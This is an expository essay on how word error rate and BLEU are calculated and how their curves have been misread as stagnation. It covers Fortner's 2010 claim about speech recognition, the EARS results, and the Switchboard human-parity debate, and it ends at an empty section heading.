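# How BLEU and word error rate shaped the appearance of stagnation in speech recognition and machine translation

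## How BLEU and word error rate are computed, and how a score can mislead about progress

Since the late 1980s, researchers in speech recognition have measured progress mainly by word error rate (WER). Researchers in machine translation have relied mainly on BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, since 2002. Both scores are simple enough to work out by hand, and both compare a machine's output with a reference, which is a human transcript or translation of the same material. More than once, the scores have levelled off over several years and observers have concluded that the field had stalled. A flat curve may well mean that the machines stopped improving, but it can also come from the test material, mistakes in the reference, or the formula itself.

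### Word error rate

A scoring program lines up the machine's transcript with the reference and counts the differences. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a reference word that the transcript lacks, and an insertion (I) is an extra word. If the reference has N words, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2022), in *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the example of a speaker who says "How are you today Patrick" and a system that outputs "Were you here today playing". The output has two substitutions, one deletion and one insertion against five reference words, so its WER is 80%. Inserted words count as errors but don't increase the number of reference words, so a bad enough transcript can score above 100%.

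Word error rate gives every error the same weight. Suppose the reference is "please send the report to Dr Patel before noon today", which has ten words. One recogniser outputs "a" instead of "the", and another outputs "after" instead of "before". Each makes one substitution in ten words and so scores 10%, but only the transcript with "after" would make someone miss a deadline.

People in the field knew from the start that word error rate (WER) counts harmless and serious errors alike. David Pallett of the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) documented the scoring rules for an early series of government tests. In *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, written for the June 1988 round, he quoted a colleague's observation that many of the best systems' errors were missing instances of "the", most of which left the meaning intact. The software could count these errors separately,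 but the official score still included them. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point by comparing a lost filler word with a lost negation. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example closer to commercial use, in which a voicemail system with a WER of 3% gets every phone number wrong. Nearly any buyer would be better off with a system that has a WER of 3.5% but gets almost all the numbers right.

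Formatting differences can also count as errors. If the reference has "set an alarm for seven thirty" and the machine writes "set an alarm for 7:30", a naive count gives one substitution and one deletion in six words, or a 33% error rate, even though the transcript is correct. Laboratories therefore convert both texts to a common form before scoring them. Aksënova and colleagues list the choices this involves, such as whether to change "wanna" to "want to" and whether to include hesitations like "uh". Two published scores are comparable only if the same choices were made for both.

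Two strings of words can often be aligned in more than one way, and the program chooses the alignment with the lowest total penalty. *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, by Fisher and Fiscus, describes NIST's software of the early 1990s, which assigned a penalty of 4 to a substitution and 3 to an insertion or a deletion, so it chose one substitution over an insertion plus a deletion. Minimising the penalty also picks up chance matches and so undercounts errors. In simulations by the speech researcher Melvyn Hunt, reported by Pallett, the effect was negligible for a good recogniser (2.46% insertions measured, against a true 2.54%). For a very bad one, the component error rates add up to a measured WER of about 154%, against a true figure of about 181%. A progress curve that begins with very bad systems therefore starts somewhat too low and slightly understates the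 improvement that follows.

WER was attractive because different laboratories could use it and get comparable numbers. When DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its first benchmark tests of continuous speech recognition in March 1987, the participants had no common scoring software. They also divided text into words differently. One system output San Diego as two words, while the official word list had it as one. Pallett's bureau combined the best features of the participants' own programs and sent everyone the result. In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991), Charles Wayne noted that the programmes "emphasize objective performance evaluation". WER suited that purpose because it needs only a reference transcript, it gives the same answer every time, and a laboratory can run it on its own system as often as it likes.

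Fisher and Fiscus asked thirteen speech scientists to compare two alignments for each of 25 sentences, and they preferred the one that matched words by sound in 292 of 325 choices. This result helps with diagnosing errors but doesn't show whether a lower WER makes a better transcript for a reader. That is still in doubt, and *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) found that WER agreed with human preferences less often than any other metric tested.

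### BLEU

A word-by-word comparison works much worse for translation, where there is no single right wording. If the reference is "the minister refused to answer questions about the budget", a good translator might also write "He would not take questions on the budget", which has a WER of 67%. "The minister agreed to answer questions about the budget" reverses the meaning but has a WER of 11%.

In *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed a looser comparison based on n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent words. For each length from one to four, the program calculates the share of n-grams in the machine's translation that also occur in the reference. These shares are the precisions p1, p2, p3 and p4. A rule called clipping counts each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without it, a system could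 score well by repeating a word likely to be in the reference. For example, if the reference contains "the" twice, clipping reduces the single-word score of the output "the the the the" from 4/4 to 2/4.

A very short output could still have near-perfect precision, so the formula includes a brevity penalty (BP). With c words in the machine's translation and r words in the reference,

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

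BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the precisions. The result lies between 0 and 1, but most researchers multiply it by 100 and speak of BLEU points. The calculation for three translations of the sentence about the minister is as follows.

| Machine's translation | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister declined to answer questions about the budget | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.66 |
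| the minister agreed to answer questions about the budget | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.66 |
| he would not take questions on the budget | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.88 | 0 |

"Declined" and "agreed" affect the score equally because neither word is in the reference, even though "agreed" reverses the meaning. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (Way, 2018) gives a more absurd example, in which "George rhododendron often takes a holiday" scores as well as "George Bush often takes a holiday" against a reference that calls Bush the President. Scrambling the unmatched words doesn't change the score either.

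The free translation scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference, and one zero makes the whole product zero. Some variants of BLEU avoid this by smoothing the counts. A common one adds one to the numerator and denominator of every precision after p1, which raises the sentence's score to about 0.19, still far below that of the translation that says the opposite of what happened. BLEU's designers meant it for whole documents, so it pools the counts from all the sentences before computing the precisions, and a single sentence cannot make the whole score zero. But the free translation still lowers the score by adding eleven n-grams of three or four words to the denominators without any matches.

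Using several references for each sentence eases the problem, since a match with any of them counts. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) compare a clumsy machine translation of 18 words and punctuation marks with four human versions. It matches on 15 of 18 single words, 10 of 17 pairs, 5 of 16 triples and 3 of 15 runs of four, which gives a score of about 0.42. However, as Way notes, there is usually only one reference, because developers hold back part of the translated text that they use for training.

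Part of the case for BLEU was that human evaluation is slow and expensive, and a developer who changes a system every day cannot convene a panel every day. Developers could also use a formula in training. Minimum error rate training, which Franz Och introduced in 2003, adjusts the weights of a statistical translation system to maximise its score on a practice set, and BLEU became the usual choice of score.

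Unlike the people who standardised WER, BLEU's creators offered evidence from human ratings. Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU's ranking of five sets of Chinese-to-English translations agreed with that of human judges, and that BLEU separated human translations from machine translations. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Two rankings of five items can agree fairly easily, and the gap between a professional translator and a machine of 2002 was far wider than the gaps between competing systems that researchers went on to measure with BLEU. Later checks, including NIST's yearly tests on Arabic and Chinese, supported BLEU in many cases, and the field settled on it. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), nearly every machine translation paper until recently gave BLEU as its main result, so there is a long record of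 scores to debate.

### Translation systems and human judges

That record spans three kinds of system. Rule-based translation applies grammar rules and dictionaries written by hand. Most systems worked this way when systematic evaluation began.

Phrase-based translation was the dominant method of machine translation from the mid-2000s to about 2016. It uses large collections of translated text to learn which phrases in one language correspond to which in another, where a "phrase" is any short run of adjacent words. It then joins phrases into a sentence that is likely in the target language.

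Neural translation uses one neural network that reads the whole sentence and writes the translation word by word. Its output can be what Way calls deceptively fluent. Occasionally it is a perfect sentence that does not translate the source at all.

BLEU counts n-gram matches, and phrase-based systems build their sentences from n-grams, so the metric may favour them. Callison-Burch and colleagues advised against using BLEU to compare systems of very different design. Only human judges can settle whether BLEU is fair in a particular comparison.

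For the ALPAC report, a 1966 review of machine translation for the US government, 36 people rated three human and three machine translations from Russian on scales of nine and ten points. The scales measured intelligibility (is this well-formed English?) and fidelity (does it carry the information in the original?). Later evaluations renamed these fluency and adequacy and cut the scales to about five points, because people could not make finer distinctions reliably. In NIST's 2005 version, fluency ran from "incomprehensible" to "flawless English" and adequacy from "none" of the meaning to "all" of it. Judges rated fluency before they saw the reference, so that knowing the meaning would not make a bad sentence seem readable. Both scales are still used. *Machine Translation between English and Syriac (East Syriac Dialect)* (2026) reports BLEU so that readers can compare its systems with earlier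 ones, and adds adequacy and fluency ratings by native speakers because BLEU alone was not enough for a language with such complex word forms.

Ranking is easier for the judge, who only has to put two or more translations of the same sentence in order. Absolute scores tend to drift because a judge's idea of what deserves a four shifts during a session, and Sharma and colleagues chose side-by-side comparison of speech transcripts for this reason. But ranking has a serious drawback for measuring progress, because it shows which of this year's systems is best but not whether they beat last year's, unless someone enters an old system again.

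Direct assessment is meant to fill that gap. Judges rate one translation at a time from 0 to 100, and the rating does not depend on which other systems took part. The organisers of a yearly contest can therefore compare results across years. WMT has been the main public contest of this kind since 2006.

To check a metric against any of these, researchers usually take a set of systems and compute the correlation between their metric scores and their average human scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The result depends heavily on which systems are in the set. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) compared eight models' translations of the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* and found a rank correlation below 0.1 between BLEU and human judges. The novel is unusually hard for BLEU because it is full of allusions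 that good translators render in different ways. For more ordinary material, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* still describes BLEU as reliable for spotting poor translations and large improvements, but weaker when the translations are already good.

A metric that correlates highly with human judgments among one year's systems may still fail to track progress. BLEU might rank ten phrase-based systems perfectly and still give a misleading score to a later system that makes a different kind of error.

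### Ways a curve can mislead

The test may get harder. Organisers rarely reuse old test sets, because developers would have seen them, and new material is seldom of exactly the same difficulty. For four of the speakers in the October 1987 speech test, the organisers used 25 sentences each, ten of which a system had got wrong in March, so an unchanged recogniser would have looked worse. In June 1988 the scoring became more lenient. When systems ran without a grammar, a word that sounded like the right one now counted as correct, which Pallett expected to improve the scores slightly. Both changes had sensible reasons, and Pallett recorded them openly, but a trend line through the three dates would mix their effects with real progress. The cleanest check is to run one fixed system on every test. If it does worse from year to year, the tests are getting harder, and new systems whose scores stay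 flat are improving.

A system may also improve in ways the metric does not count. If the reference translation says "refused", a system that used to write "agreed" and now writes "declined" has corrected a serious error, but its BLEU score stays the same because neither word matches the reference. If the system then chooses freer and more natural wording, its score can fall. Word error rate can also hide a decline because it counts every word error equally, as when a recogniser learns to get "the" right but begins to confuse "before" and "after". If uncounted improvements explain a flat curve, people who compare old and new output without knowing which is which should prefer the new.

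Errors in the references set a floor on the measured error rate, because developers have to treat the human version as perfect and it often is not. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a slide from a test of searching recorded speech, gives a WER of 10.3% for the human closed captions in the collection. If those captions had been the reference, a perfect recogniser would have scored about 10%. Smaller flaws matter more as machines improve. Suppose that 3% of the words in a reference are wrong and that the machine's own errors fall elsewhere. If a system halves its true error rate from 6% to 3%, its score falls from about 9% to 6%, a drop of a third. If a much better system halves its true error rate from 1% to 0.5%, its score falls from 4% to 3.5%, a drop of an eighth. Measured progress slows even though the machine is improving at the same rate, and correcting the reference would remove this effect.

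Tuning to the metric, by contrast, usually makes progress look greater than it is. Von Neumann and colleagues say that a metric for ranking systems should be "unfoolable", with no obvious way to raise the score without raising the quality. Neither BLEU nor WER fully meets that standard. Translation edit rate, a relative of WER, counts the changes needed to turn a machine's translation into the reference. According to Way, it favours short output, and a system tuned on it tends to produce sentences that are too brief. Tuning is also inexact, since the system with the best BLEU score on the practice set will not always have the best score on the test. Where tuning has inflated the scores, human ratings should rise more slowly than the scores do.

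A flat curve may also be accurate, because existing methods had stopped producing improvements and the output was no better than it had been two years before. This should be the starting assumption more often than it is, since harder tests, a metric that misses real improvements, and faulty references can together explain away nearly any disappointing curve afterwards. Each of those explanations can be checked. If a fixed system scores the same on the old and new tests, careful correction of the references changes little, and judges cannot tell this year's output from last year's, the field really had stalled.

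## The speech recognition curve that was declared flat in 2010

In early May 2010, an essay pronouncing speech recognition dead, *Rest in Peas* (Fortner, 2010), spread across technology websites. Fortner wrote that recognisers had stopped improving on conversational speech in 2001, at an accuracy of about 80%, while people reach as much as 98%. He said that more text and faster computers had made no difference after that, that DARPA had moved its funding elsewhere, and that NIST had stopped testing conversational speech after 2002. Alan Turing and Ray Kurzweil had expected machines to learn speech first and become intelligent through it. Fortner concluded that the order was now reversed, because nobody could fully solve speech recognition without building artificial intelligence first.

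In the discussion under Slashdot's *Rest In Peas* (2010), readers argued from experience with their own phones, whereas Fortner had a measurement. One reader said that Google's voice input got nearly everything right, and another said that it produced gibberish unless he put on an American accent.

### The NIST chart

The measurement came from a chart of word error rates (WER) in NIST's tests since 1988. An early version of the chart, NIST's *Speech to Text*, has a separate line for each task. The first tasks were read speech with vocabularies of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 words. Later ones included spontaneous speech, broadcasts and telephone conversation. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* labels the same lines with the names of the test collections. The line for telephone conversation is labeled Switchboard, after a collection of calls between strangers about a set topic.

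The vertical axis is logarithmic, running from 1% to 100%, so a fall from 40% to 20% looks as large as a fall from 4% to 2%, and a field that removes the same fraction of its errors every year produces a straight downward slope. This scale is a fair way to draw progress, but the chart is easy to misread because its lines don't join up. Each time recognisers became good at one task, the organisers added a harder one, and a new line began near the top. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) gives the first reported word error rate on Switchboard as about 78%. The right-hand edge of the chart therefore shows the hardest tasks and the highest error rates. A line may also stop there because NIST stopped the test.

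Fortner reproduced only the Switchboard line. Two days after the Slashdot discussion began, Mark Bahner called this cherry-picking in a comment on the economics blog EconLog (2010). He pointed out that the Switchboard line ended in 2002, so it could hardly show what happened next, and that another line for conversational speech on the same chart continued to 2004 and kept falling.

Fortner was right that the telephone tests had ended but wrong about the date by two years, and those two years saw some of the fastest improvement on record. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone conversations in April 2002, spring 2003 and October 2004, the last in English, Mandarin and Arabic. From 2005 to 2009 the speech tests covered only meetings. Meetings are conversation too, and the switch to them fits the older pattern of moving to something harder. When NIST included some meetings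 in its April 2002 test, recognisers did about as well with a microphone close to each speaker as they did on telephone calls, but made nearly twice as many errors with a single distant microphone.

### Telephone error rates from 2000 to 2004

In 2002 DARPA began a programme called EARS (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text), which paid several teams to cut error rates on broadcasts and telephone calls. According to Woodland's *EARS STT Overview* (2004), the programme measured progress with NIST's yearly tests, which used new recordings each time, and a "progress test" that stayed the same from year to year. The organisers kept the reference transcripts and detailed results secret so that nobody could tune a system to them. DARPA asked the teams to cut the error rate by an average of 27% a year and made the programme's continuation depend on meeting the targets.

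The table compares the two kinds of test. The yearly figures come from NIST (2000); Hain and colleagues; Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues (2006), *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*; and Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*. The fixed-test figures come from Woodland and from Prasad and colleagues.

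| Year | WER of a leading system on that year's NIST telephone test | WER on the fixed EARS telephone test |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 25.4% | – |
| 2002 | 23.9% | 27.8% (baseline) |
| 2003 | 20.4% | 17.4% |
| 2004 | 16.0% | 13.5% |

The yearly figures, which look like a plateau followed by a steep fall, mix easy and hard recordings. The 2000 test included CallHome, a collection of calls to relatives and close friends. By 2002 NIST had replaced those calls with more Switchboard material, some of it from mobile phones. In 2003 it added Fisher, a new collection in which paid volunteers discussed topics such as health and relationships. Error rates depend heavily on which calls are used. One of Hain and colleagues' simpler recognisers had an error rate of 25.2% on the original Switchboard calls and 42.5% on calls from mobile phones. Prasad and colleagues report a recogniser with 24.9% errors on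 the Switchboard part of the 2003 test and 17.9% on the Fisher part. Some of the drop between 2002 and 2003 must come from easier calls, and the small drop between 2000 and 2002, roughly the period Fortner saw as flat, may understate or overstate the real improvement.

There is one comparison on identical recordings for the years just before that stretch. Dragon Systems, which made the dictation program NaturallySpeaking, ran its 1998 recogniser on the March 2000 test and had a word error rate of 30.0%. The best single system of 2000 made 15% fewer errors. Dragon's may not have been the best recogniser of 1998, so 15% is an uncertain estimate of two years' progress, but it doesn't suggest that progress was stalling just before 2001.

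The fixed test is much better evidence for the years after 2002. *Advances in transcription of broadcast news and conversational telephone speech* (Matsoukas, Gauvain and colleagues, 2006) reports that the error rate on this test fell by 51% for telephone speech between May 2002 and September 2004, and by 47% for broadcasts. These figures somewhat overstate the progress, because the 27.8% baseline came from the 2002 systems of the research company BBN. A Cambridge University system had won that year's NIST evaluation by a clear margin, so a better team could have beaten the baseline from the start.

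The second year is free of that problem. Two comparisons with different weaknesses both show error rates falling by more than a fifth that year. BBN and its French partner LIMSI cut their error rate on the fixed test from 17.5% in 2003 to 13.5% in 2004, a drop of 23%. On different recordings, those of NIST's 2003 test, IBM's 2004 system had an error rate of 16.1%, which was 21% lower than the 20.4% of the best 2003 system. IBM could have studied the 2003 test in the meantime, since old tests became practice material, but nobody could study the fixed test because it was kept hidden.

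BBN's results also contradict Fortner's statement that extra data made no difference. BBN had been training its recogniser on 370 hours of calls. When it added 1,930 hours of Fisher calls and their transcripts, with no other change, the error rate on the 2003 test fell from 24.6% to 21.5%. Better training methods and other refinements each brought a further gain of half a point or less. The 2004 system also needed far less computing time than its predecessor, about 18 times the length of the recording instead of 480. Fortner could reasonably have argued that extra data brought diminishing returns. Hain and colleagues had found that trebling a training set of 20 hours removed more than four percentage points of error, while trebling it again removed only 1.6. But the EARS teams still reduced their error rates by obtaining several times as much data as before.

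If anything, WER slightly understated the teams' progress. Woodland reports that they were already worried that uncertain reference transcripts limited how low the error rate could go, since human transcribers often disagree about unclear passages. The teams proposed scoring only the words on which two independent transcribers agreed. They found that this lowered every error rate by roughly the same absolute amount, which makes the percentage improvements larger.

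### The money and the missing years

DARPA's EARS programme ended in 2004, while error rates were still falling quickly, so the dates don't support Fortner's claim that DARPA shifted its priorities after accuracy had levelled off. BBN and LIMSI comfortably beat the programme's 2004 target of 15.6%, and its plan contained telephone targets for 2005 and 2007, the last of them 5.6%.

Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, gave a different account of the funding in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He agreed that DARPA had cut some speech projects in 2001, mainly those on spoken dialogue, but attributed the cuts to the attacks of 11 September. The agency then started a large programme called GALE to interpret speech and text in several languages, chiefly for security purposes. Public funding for recognition also continued after Fortner's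 essay. *Babel Overview* (2011), from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sets out yearly evaluations in a "surprise language", with WER as one of the measures. The task on Fortner's line, transcribing English telephone conversations, had lost its sponsor.

Pieraccini also objected to quoting one accuracy figure for the whole technology. Recognisers tuned for a particular service could correctly recognise more than 90% of what callers said. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* complained that Fortner had overlooked voice search and dictation on mobile phones, which people were starting to use heavily. Both points are sound, but commercial success with short requests doesn't show that machines had become better at transcribing a conversation between two strangers, and Fortner had acknowledged that limited vocabularies worked well.

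Speech recognition of telephone conversation is poorly documented for the years from 2005 to 2010. Fortner mentions that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked in 2006 and found no change, but he gives no error rate. His complaint about method is better supported. He thought that the core of the recognisers had stayed the same for decades and that the gains came from data and processors, and specialists were saying something similar. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005) observed in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* that systems kept improving although the basic way they processed sound had hardly changed.

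### The first deep-network results on Switchboard

The standard recogniser of that period used a hidden Markov model (HMM), which treats a word as a chain of short sound states and assigns a probability to each step from one state to the next. The recogniser typically took a slice of sound every hundredth of a second. It used Gaussian mixtures, which describe the typical sound of a state as a sum of bell-shaped curves, to score how well each slice fitted each state. A language model then gave higher scores to likely sequences of words.

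In August 2011, fifteen months after the essay, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu presented a recogniser that kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network that had seven hidden layers. Researchers had built such hybrids since around 1990, and Bourlard and Morgan's *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition* describes hybrids with fairly simple networks. The new network was far deeper and distinguished many more sound states. Seide and his colleagues trained it and a conventional recogniser on the same 309 hours of Switchboard calls. On the Fisher part of NIST's 2003 test, the word error rate was 27.4% for the conventional system and 18.5% for the deep network system, a reduction of about a third.

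Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups gathered this and other results in a 2012 overview. On a second test, the Switchboard calls from 2000, the deep network cut the error rate from 23.6% to 16.1%, again by about a third. The gain was smaller on broadcast news, where the error rate fell from 18.8% to 17.5% with 50 hours of training speech, a relative drop of 7%.

WER therefore showed the improvement from the new method at once, in the first large test on conversational speech, and the drop was too large to attribute to scoring rules or lucky test material. But a list of the best scores ever achieved would not have shown it, because the deep network of 2011 was no more accurate than the best systems of 2004. That year, BBN had already reached 17.9% on the same Fisher part of the 2003 test, before it added its better training methods, and IBM had reached 16.1% on the whole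 test, including the harder Switchboard part.

To reach similar scores, the older systems had trained on about 2,000 hours of speech or more, adapted to each speaker, and gone over each recording several times, often combining the output of several recognisers. The deep network made a single pass and did not adapt to the speaker. Hinton and colleagues list a conventional system with adaptation, several passes and 2,000 hours of training speech at 18.6%, almost exactly the deep network's score. The advance showed up when the systems were compared with equal training data and equal effort. A good conventional system around 2011 still scored about where BBN had been in 2004, which is the best available evidence that progress on Gaussian systems had indeed slowed after EARS. The evidence is weak, because it compares different laboratories and nobody was still being paid to improve those systems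 as far as possible.

### Whether chasing lower error rates delayed new methods

A metric can register every improvement correctly and still hold a field back if researchers drop ideas that don't immediately improve the score. Bourlard (1995) made this argument in a conference paper, *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, and Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) developed it in a journal article with the same title. Laboratories had spent years adjusting the leading method, so it sat at a local minimum where any small change made it worse, although a very different design might be better. Almost any sufficiently new idea would lack those years of adjustment and would raise the error rate at first. If reviewers and sponsors insist on a lower WER in every paper, researchers will abandon such ideas early. Bourlard gave examples of research that eventually succeeded after a period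 of worse results, including one in which the error rate rose to 130%.

EARS looks like the sort of arrangement he had in mind. A team that must remove about a quarter of its errors every year, or see the programme cancelled, has good reason to collect more recordings and little reason to start again with an unfamiliar model. BBN's largest gain in 2004 came from data. Neural networks had only a small place in the programme. LIMSI used one as a language model, for a gain of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

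The best reply is that most ideas that raise the error rate are simply worse, and researchers who stop requiring lower error rates lose their means of telling the promising failures from the rest. Requiring a lower WER also does not oblige anyone to beat the most heavily tuned system in the world. Seide and his colleagues did not do that in 2011, but they beat a conventional recogniser trained on the same data, by a margin that other laboratories could check on their own recordings. Within a few years, hybrids went from two decades of marginal status to being central to the field. Without a shared metric, researchers might have argued about them for much longer.

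On balance, the reply answers the complaint about the metric but leaves much of the complaint about sponsors unanswered. It is hard to say how much time the field lost. A 2011-style network would have been very slow to train on 1996 computers, and the large collections of transcribed calls did not yet exist. Longer-term funding might have brought deep networks forward by some years, though probably not by fifteen.

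### What speech researchers expected

Fortner correctly suspected that researchers kept their bad news to themselves. In 1997 Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield asked people at a leading speech recognition workshop to name the year in which each of twelve predictions would come true. The answers were so pessimistic that the organisers worried about the effect on funders and agreed not to publish them. Moore published them eight years later, together with a second round, in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (2005). One participant in the first round answered every question with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years before and would stay valid for another 25.

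Moore repeated the survey every six years. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports the median answers for the prediction that recognition would be as accurate as an average human transcriber.

| Year of survey | People who replied to the survey | Median year for human-level accuracy | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 9% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 19% |
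| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 19% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 4% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 0% |

Between 1997 and 2009, the expected date slipped by fifteen years. The 2003 round is the most surprising because the workshop took place that December, in the middle of EARS, when error rates on the fixed test had just dropped by more than a third. Several of the programme's teams stayed on for a meeting of their own. Yet the attendees, not all of them from EARS, put human-level accuracy 27 years away. Few of them can have expected the recent gains to simply continue.

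When Fortner wrote his essay a few months after the 2009 round, his pessimism about human-level recognition was close to professional opinion. The experts were also attached to their methods. In 2009, 29% said that most recognisers would never completely abandon hidden Markov models, and the median date for abandoning them was 2033. By 2015 only 9% said never, and the median had moved to 2025. Laboratories were claiming human-level transcription of Switchboard calls by 2016, nineteen years before the median date experts had given for it in 2009. The later rounds are small, and different people answered each time, so the exact dates deserve little weight. But opinion changed a lot between 2009 and 2015, and the change came after deep networks had lowered the error rates.

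### Verdict on the flat curve

Fortner's line ended in 2002 because a test series changed, and he mistook the end of the line for the end of progress. Error rates on a fixed, secret test then halved in little more than two years. Progress in transcribing telephone calls probably did slow between 2005 and 2010, as money and attention went elsewhere and the established method had less room for improvement. The evidence for this is thin because NIST no longer ran the test that would have shown it. WER was still a roughly accurate measure of progress on telephone speech in these years. It fell when the EARS teams improved their systems, and it fell by a third when deep networks replaced Gaussian mixtures under equal conditions. The mistake was to extend a discontinued line to 2010 and beyond.

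## Switchboard and the claim of human-level transcription

Deep networks kept cutting the error rate on telephone speech after 2011, and within five years the debate had shifted from whether speech recognition had stalled to whether it was solved. In October 2016 a team at Microsoft announced that its system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. The claim reached the mainstream news, and IBM disputed it within months.

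Both companies used recordings from NIST's 2000 evaluation. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts*, these consist of 20 Switchboard conversations between strangers and 20 CallHome conversations between relatives or friends. "The Switchboard error rate" usually means the rate on only the calls between strangers. Those 20 calls have 40 speakers, about two hours of speech and 21,400 words, so one percentage point of WER is about 214 words. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives Cambridge University's error rate in the original evaluation as 19.3%. IBM had reached 8.0% by 2015.

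### Two measurements of human error

For years researchers had quoted 4% as the human error rate on recorded phone conversations. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that figure to an article that credited it only to a "personal communication", so they measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the team included the NIST calls without comment. One transcriber typed each clip from scratch, and another listened again and corrected the text. They heard the same short clips as the machine, with one speaker at a time and no surrounding conversation. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the machine. The machine's lead on Switchboard was about twenty words, which could easily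 be due to chance.

IBM's researchers thought Microsoft's 5.9% estimate of human error looked high. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) measured human performance much more carefully. Three transcribers with good records on earlier projects worked separately, spending 12 to 14 times the length of the recording. They knew about the experiment and had studied the reference transcripts' conventions. A senior colleague then checked their work. Their final error rates on Switchboard were 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6%, and IBM took the lowest as the human level. The same transcriber had an error rate of only 6.8% on CallHome, mainly because he or she left out far fewer words than Microsoft's transcribers. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) suggested that hearing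 the entire conversation helped.

IBM's system scored 5.5% and 10.3%, and Saon and colleagues concluded that nobody had matched people on this task. But 5.5% is slightly better than their weakest transcriber's score, even after the senior colleague's corrections. In August 2017 Microsoft matched IBM's best transcriber at 5.1% on Switchboard. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) now described human accuracy as a range that depends on effort. The journal version of the 2016 paper has a more cautious title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and limits its claim to cases with "sufficient matched training data".

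Microsoft's figure for human error is more useful to a company deciding whether to keep paying a transcription firm. IBM's is better for judging how much of the speech a careful listener can make out, and by that standard the 2016 announcement was premature, especially for CallHome. Saon and colleagues called human-level accuracy on CallHome "a distant dream". Four years later, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reported in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* that the same laboratory had reached it.

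| Transcriber | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft system, August 2017 | 5.1% | – |
| IBM system, 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Professionals in Microsoft's weekly batch | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Best of IBM's three transcribers | 5.1% | 6.8% |

### Familiar voices and a familiar test

Of the 40 Switchboard test speakers, 36 also appear in the calls laboratories used to train their systems, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues thought this overlap made the systems look better than they were. Stolcke and Droppo checked Microsoft's results speaker by speaker and found that its system averaged 5.9% errors on the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones. Human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these speakers, averaged 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four new speakers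 were probably harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to rule out some benefit from familiar voices, but the close match between human and machine makes a large benefit unlikely.

Laboratories had also been working on this test since 2000, and Tüske and colleagues say they adjusted their system's settings on it. NIST's telephone tests of 2002, 2003 and 2004 are a useful comparison because researchers had left them alone for more than a decade. IBM's 2017 system had error rates of 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.7% on them, compared with 5.5% on Switchboard. Tüske and colleagues quote human error rates of 6.0%, 4.5% and 4.7% for those tests. IBM's system was thus 2.3 to 3.5 points behind people on the NIST tests, but only 0.4 points behind the best transcriber on Switchboard. Tuning may explain much of this difference, along with familiar voices and differences between the calls.

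The rate of progress on Switchboard carried over much better to other tests. Between 2017 and 2021, IBM's error rate fell by 22% on Switchboard, by 24% on the 2002 test and by 32% on the 2004 test. If the researchers had mainly been learning the quirks of Switchboard, the error rate should have fallen less on the other tests.

### Commercial systems on real calls

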